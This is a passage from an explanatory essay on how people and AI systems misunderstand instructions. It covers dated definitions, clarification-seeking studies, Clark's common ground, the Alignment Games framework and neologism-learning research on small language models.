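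Asking an expert usually costs more than asking the manager, but a third party can catch errors that the first two share, such as mistaking beeches for elms. It can also expose a private code, as the third player did for pairs with opposite codes in Kondylidis and colleagues' game. A second AI model is a cheaper third party, but it may make the same mistakes if it was trained on similar text. Sometimes a third party adds a third meaning, as seems to have happened with "responsive" documents. Other speakers defer to botanists about which trees are elms, but no expert has that authority over which files the manager wanted to keep.

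The most laborious method is to write a dated definition into the instruction and keep it current. An instruction could say that "inactive" means unused for 12 months, that this was the company's definition on 1 March 2026, and that the system must ask before deleting anything if the definition has changed. If the system's reports include the same definition and date, a colleague who reads years later that it deleted 1,200 inactive accounts will know what "inactive" meant. Many ordinary questions need similar detail. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists "Who was the president?", which needs a year, and "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

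The words in a dated definition can still change meaning. If the company's app began to log users in automatically every night, no account with the app would ever count as inactive. A date also wouldn't have explained the fall in the manager's monthly figure, because two models can apply the same definition differently. Her reports would also need to name the model, and she would have to test each new model on files she had already labelled.

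### Whether AI systems ask what people mean

All these methods depend on a person suspecting a problem, but an AI system could also ask for clarification. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous in the dataset. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only for an answer, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models requested it even less often when they also received relevant passages from Wikipedia.

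Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show that they do. However, most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognising ambiguity came from a tendency to give that answer. The task was to answer the question, which may have discouraged the models from asking a clarifying one. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026.

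Newer systems ask for clarification, at least when something is plainly missing. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent had to filter bank transactions but did not know for which company. It asked for the company's name, where to save the result and in what format. When it had the full instruction, it finished the job without asking. A mismatch in meaning is harder to notice because nothing is missing from the instruction. "Delete every file that contains personal data" looks complete to both parties, even if they understand "personal data" differently.

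Coding agents have a related weakness. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three agents worked out about a task with what they needed to know before writing code. All three did best on the user's intent and the scope of the task. OpenAI's Codex covered only about 42% of the necessary points about what the data meant and a similar share about how the code was organised.

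Even a good question can have an unwelcome effect on the person who answers it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that they needed to install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. It might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement in this way.

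People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading its recommendations, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just stated, while the other group received options chosen at random. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations.

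But within the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of recommendations when a question had covered the part containing the error, and 43% when it had not. They also pointed out the error less often when a question had covered that part (23% compared with 37%). They seem to have checked the installation plan less carefully after discussing installation. Likewise, a manager who has just answered a question about personal data may assume that the matter is settled.

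### How people repair misunderstandings

Since the 1980s, the psychologist Herbert Clark has studied how people establish that they understand each other. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. Some of it is *personal* and comes from experiences that particular people have had together. The rest is *communal* and comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or English speakers. People take most word meanings for granted as communal common ground, but they can be wrong, since common ground depends on what they believe they share.

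If Ken and Maggy plan to meet at the British Museum, each must not only expect to go there but also believe that the other expects to, believe that the other believes this, and so on. Four levels of this require 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 beliefs for two people and more than 11,000 for ten, and nobody keeps track of that many. David Lewis proposed that people instead rely on a *basis*, such as having agreed aloud to meet at noon. Both know that they made the agreement, and each can tell from it that the other knows this too and that they both expect to meet.

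A dated definition could serve as a basis in roughly this sense, because the manager knows it is in the instruction and can expect the system to have read it. But they share only the text, and may still apply it differently.

People check their common ground as they talk, a process that Clark calls *grounding*. In a conversation he quotes, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She is unsure about the phrase and repeats "Have a car?" Roger says "Yeah", and she answers no. Neither treats the question as understood until they have cleared up the doubt. People ground what they say only "well enough for current purposes", so they don't need to be certain.

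*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) looks for similar steps when people and AI systems solve puzzles together. One partner asks which red piece the other means, gets another detail, and places the piece. But *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that people start such exchanges more often than language models do.

People don't always respond to requests for repair either. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) examined 70 technical support conversations between people about the Ubuntu operating system. In the conversations that made no progress, 11 of 36 requests for repair went unanswered, compared with 9 of 33 in the most successful ones. These rates are similar, so unanswered requests don't explain much of the failure.

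Grounding requires feedback, and a newspaper reporter gets none from readers while writing. Clark says reporters have to imagine their readers and guess what those readers know. Someone who writes a standing instruction for an AI system, or reads a report it produced last year, faces a similar difficulty.

Clark sees a further problem in that chatbots have no life history to draw on for personal common ground, and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is that of English speakers. A nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can discuss leptons with a chatbot as she would with a colleague. The chatbot may well have learned physicists' vocabulary from their papers, but she lacks the kind of evidence that a colleague's training gives her about which community's usage he follows.

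### Alignment Games

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way for people and AI systems to repair differences in how they understand a task. In its main example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bolder shapes and less text. If the person replies that the poster is "too childish", the system may change the colours and keep the text.

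Subramonyam and colleagues describe each party's understanding of a task as a *frame*. It includes the attributes the party considers relevant, such as colour and amount of text, and the values it prefers for them. It also covers how the attributes depend on one another, what requirements the result must meet and what matters most. Two frames can differ in any of these. In the poster example, the person's frame includes the amount of text and the system's doesn't, so discussing colours won't fix the problem.

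An alignment game is a series of *moves* that reveal, change or test part of a frame. Subramonyam and colleagues group the moves by what they affect:

- **The situation:** giving an example or a counterexample, or saying that people will see the poster from across a hallway.
- **The way a party forms its interpretation:** asking what "playful" means, or whether the design would still work in black and white.
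- **The frame itself:** comparing two values to find out which one the other party means, setting a requirement, or agreeing on a unit of measurement, such as points instead of pixels for font size.

The other party can accept, reject or partly follow each move, and its response gives both parties new evidence. They stop when their remaining differences no longer matter for the task, much as Clark's speakers do. Suppose the office manager's system showed her that its frame for "personal data" included employers' addresses. She could remove that attribute, then give the system three borderline files and check how it handled them.

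Nobody has tested whether the framework works. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate it with problems that users had reported in three existing systems, including a quiz generator that had trouble identifying what was important in a textbook passage. They suggest that a teacher could have removed word frequency from the system's criteria and given more weight to causal explanations. But they acknowledge not knowing whether these changes would have helped, or even whether a difference in interpretation caused the problem. They also say that the frame a system displays may not match its internal processing. It is therefore safest to treat the frame as a prediction of how the system will behave. If the manager removes an attribute from the display and the system still flags the same files, that attribute wasn't what she needed to change.

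### New words for unfamiliar concepts

These methods assume that people have words for the difference, or at least for the attributes involved. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people often lack such words. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts, and they conclude that the two need new words, or *neologisms*. Some would teach machines a human concept, and others would give people a name for a machine's concept.

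One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move against Lee Sedol in 2016 that top players found very surprising. They think the move may have reflected a general pattern for which people still have no concept. Another example is the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers identified concepts in it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. A new word for such a concept would let players refer to it without describing it each time, and would discourage them from assuming that it matches a familiar concept. If researchers find something in a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and call it "sentiment", they may stop looking for how it differs from what people mean by that word.

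Hewitt and his co-authors mostly accept the objection that people can describe a new concept in existing words, but answer that language would be much less useful if we had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They answer the objection that the gap will close as models improve by arguing that it may widen when machines surpass people, because people can't yet do what such machines do. That is plausible for chess and Go, but it doesn't show that the concept behind "personal data" needs a new word. They also point out that people can name a concept without understanding it.

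Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to teach a model a new word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each word or piece of a word. The method has four steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. Collect answers that show the intended behaviour, such as answers of a single sentence. After each question, add a request for "a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word.
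3. Train only the new word's embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give those answers. Keep the rest of the model frozen.
4. Ask the model what the word means, put its reply in place of the word, and measure whether the behaviour is similar.

They call the replies *self-verbalizations* and the substitution *plug-in evaluation*. The score is

(*x* − *b*)/(*t* − *b*),

where *b* is the model's normal behaviour, *t* is the behaviour in the training answers and *x* is the behaviour with the new word or its replacement. A score of 100% means that the word closed the whole gap.

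They trained words for seven behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using 2,100 training examples for each.

| Target behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
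| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The long descriptions are notable because nobody had told Gemma what the words were for. But Gemma only answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into the final prompt. If Gemma's answers were wrong or flattering, Gemini could have described features of the answers instead of conveying their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the frequent use of "like".

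For ordinary behaviours, a new word may offer little that English doesn't. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on another small model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain instructions. Their word for answers suited to children closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for plain instructions.

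The best evidence that new words help comes from a behaviour that is hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead.

### What "lack" has in common with "brief"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, and one it gave was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. "Lack" also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects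 on models.

The experiment shows that "lack" and the new word have a similar effect in one kind of request, but sharing a meaning would take more than that. A bus driver will stop for a red light or for a passenger who rings the bell, though the two signals mean different things. "Brief" applies to some answers and not others, and calling an answer brief implies that it is not long. If "lack" meant the same to Gemma, the model should also apply it to short answers that other people had written and draw the same conclusions from it. The plug-in test measured neither of these.

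"Lack" also looks less strange next to the other synonyms Gemma proposed. Asking for "a text answer" closed 60% of the gap, nearly as much as "lack", while "record" closed none of it. So the form of the request alone doesn't shorten answers, but ordinary words can. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that they should leave something out.

Later methods come closer to testing meaning. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained new words on definitions instead of examples and found that negating a word suppressed the behaviour it otherwise increased. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) let the model produce the new word itself, then trained it to recognise the word's instances, compare them and say what change would stop the word from applying. A model that could do this with new cases would have much more in common with a competent speaker, though the two could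 still differ on where the word stops applying.

### Repairing words with words

One remaining objection is that a repair seems impossible to finish if every repair needs another. The manager can explain "personal data" as information about an identifiable person, but she and the system may differ about "identifiable". If she defines that word too, they may differ about the words in the new definition. Kripke's sceptic made the same move when he asked what you had meant by "count".

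The regress follows only if every repair consists of more words. Subramonyam and colleagues note that a party can also point to an example, change something or try out an interpretation. The manager can show the system a file and see whether it moves the file to the right folder. Hewitt and colleagues checked their new words in a similar way, by counting the sentences in Gemma's answers, which they could do without first deciding what Gemma meant by "lack".

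The manager can see that a file is in the wrong folder without knowing which rule the system follows. Different rules will fit whatever the system has done, so its actions may need interpreting too, as Quine's "gavagai" did. But she can still correct mistakes in the files she has checked, whatever the system means by its words. She has to rely on a sample for the rest.

This works only if she can see what the system did and still undo it. She could therefore tell the system to move the files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them. She should also open some of the files the system left in place, because any it missed won't be in the holding folder.
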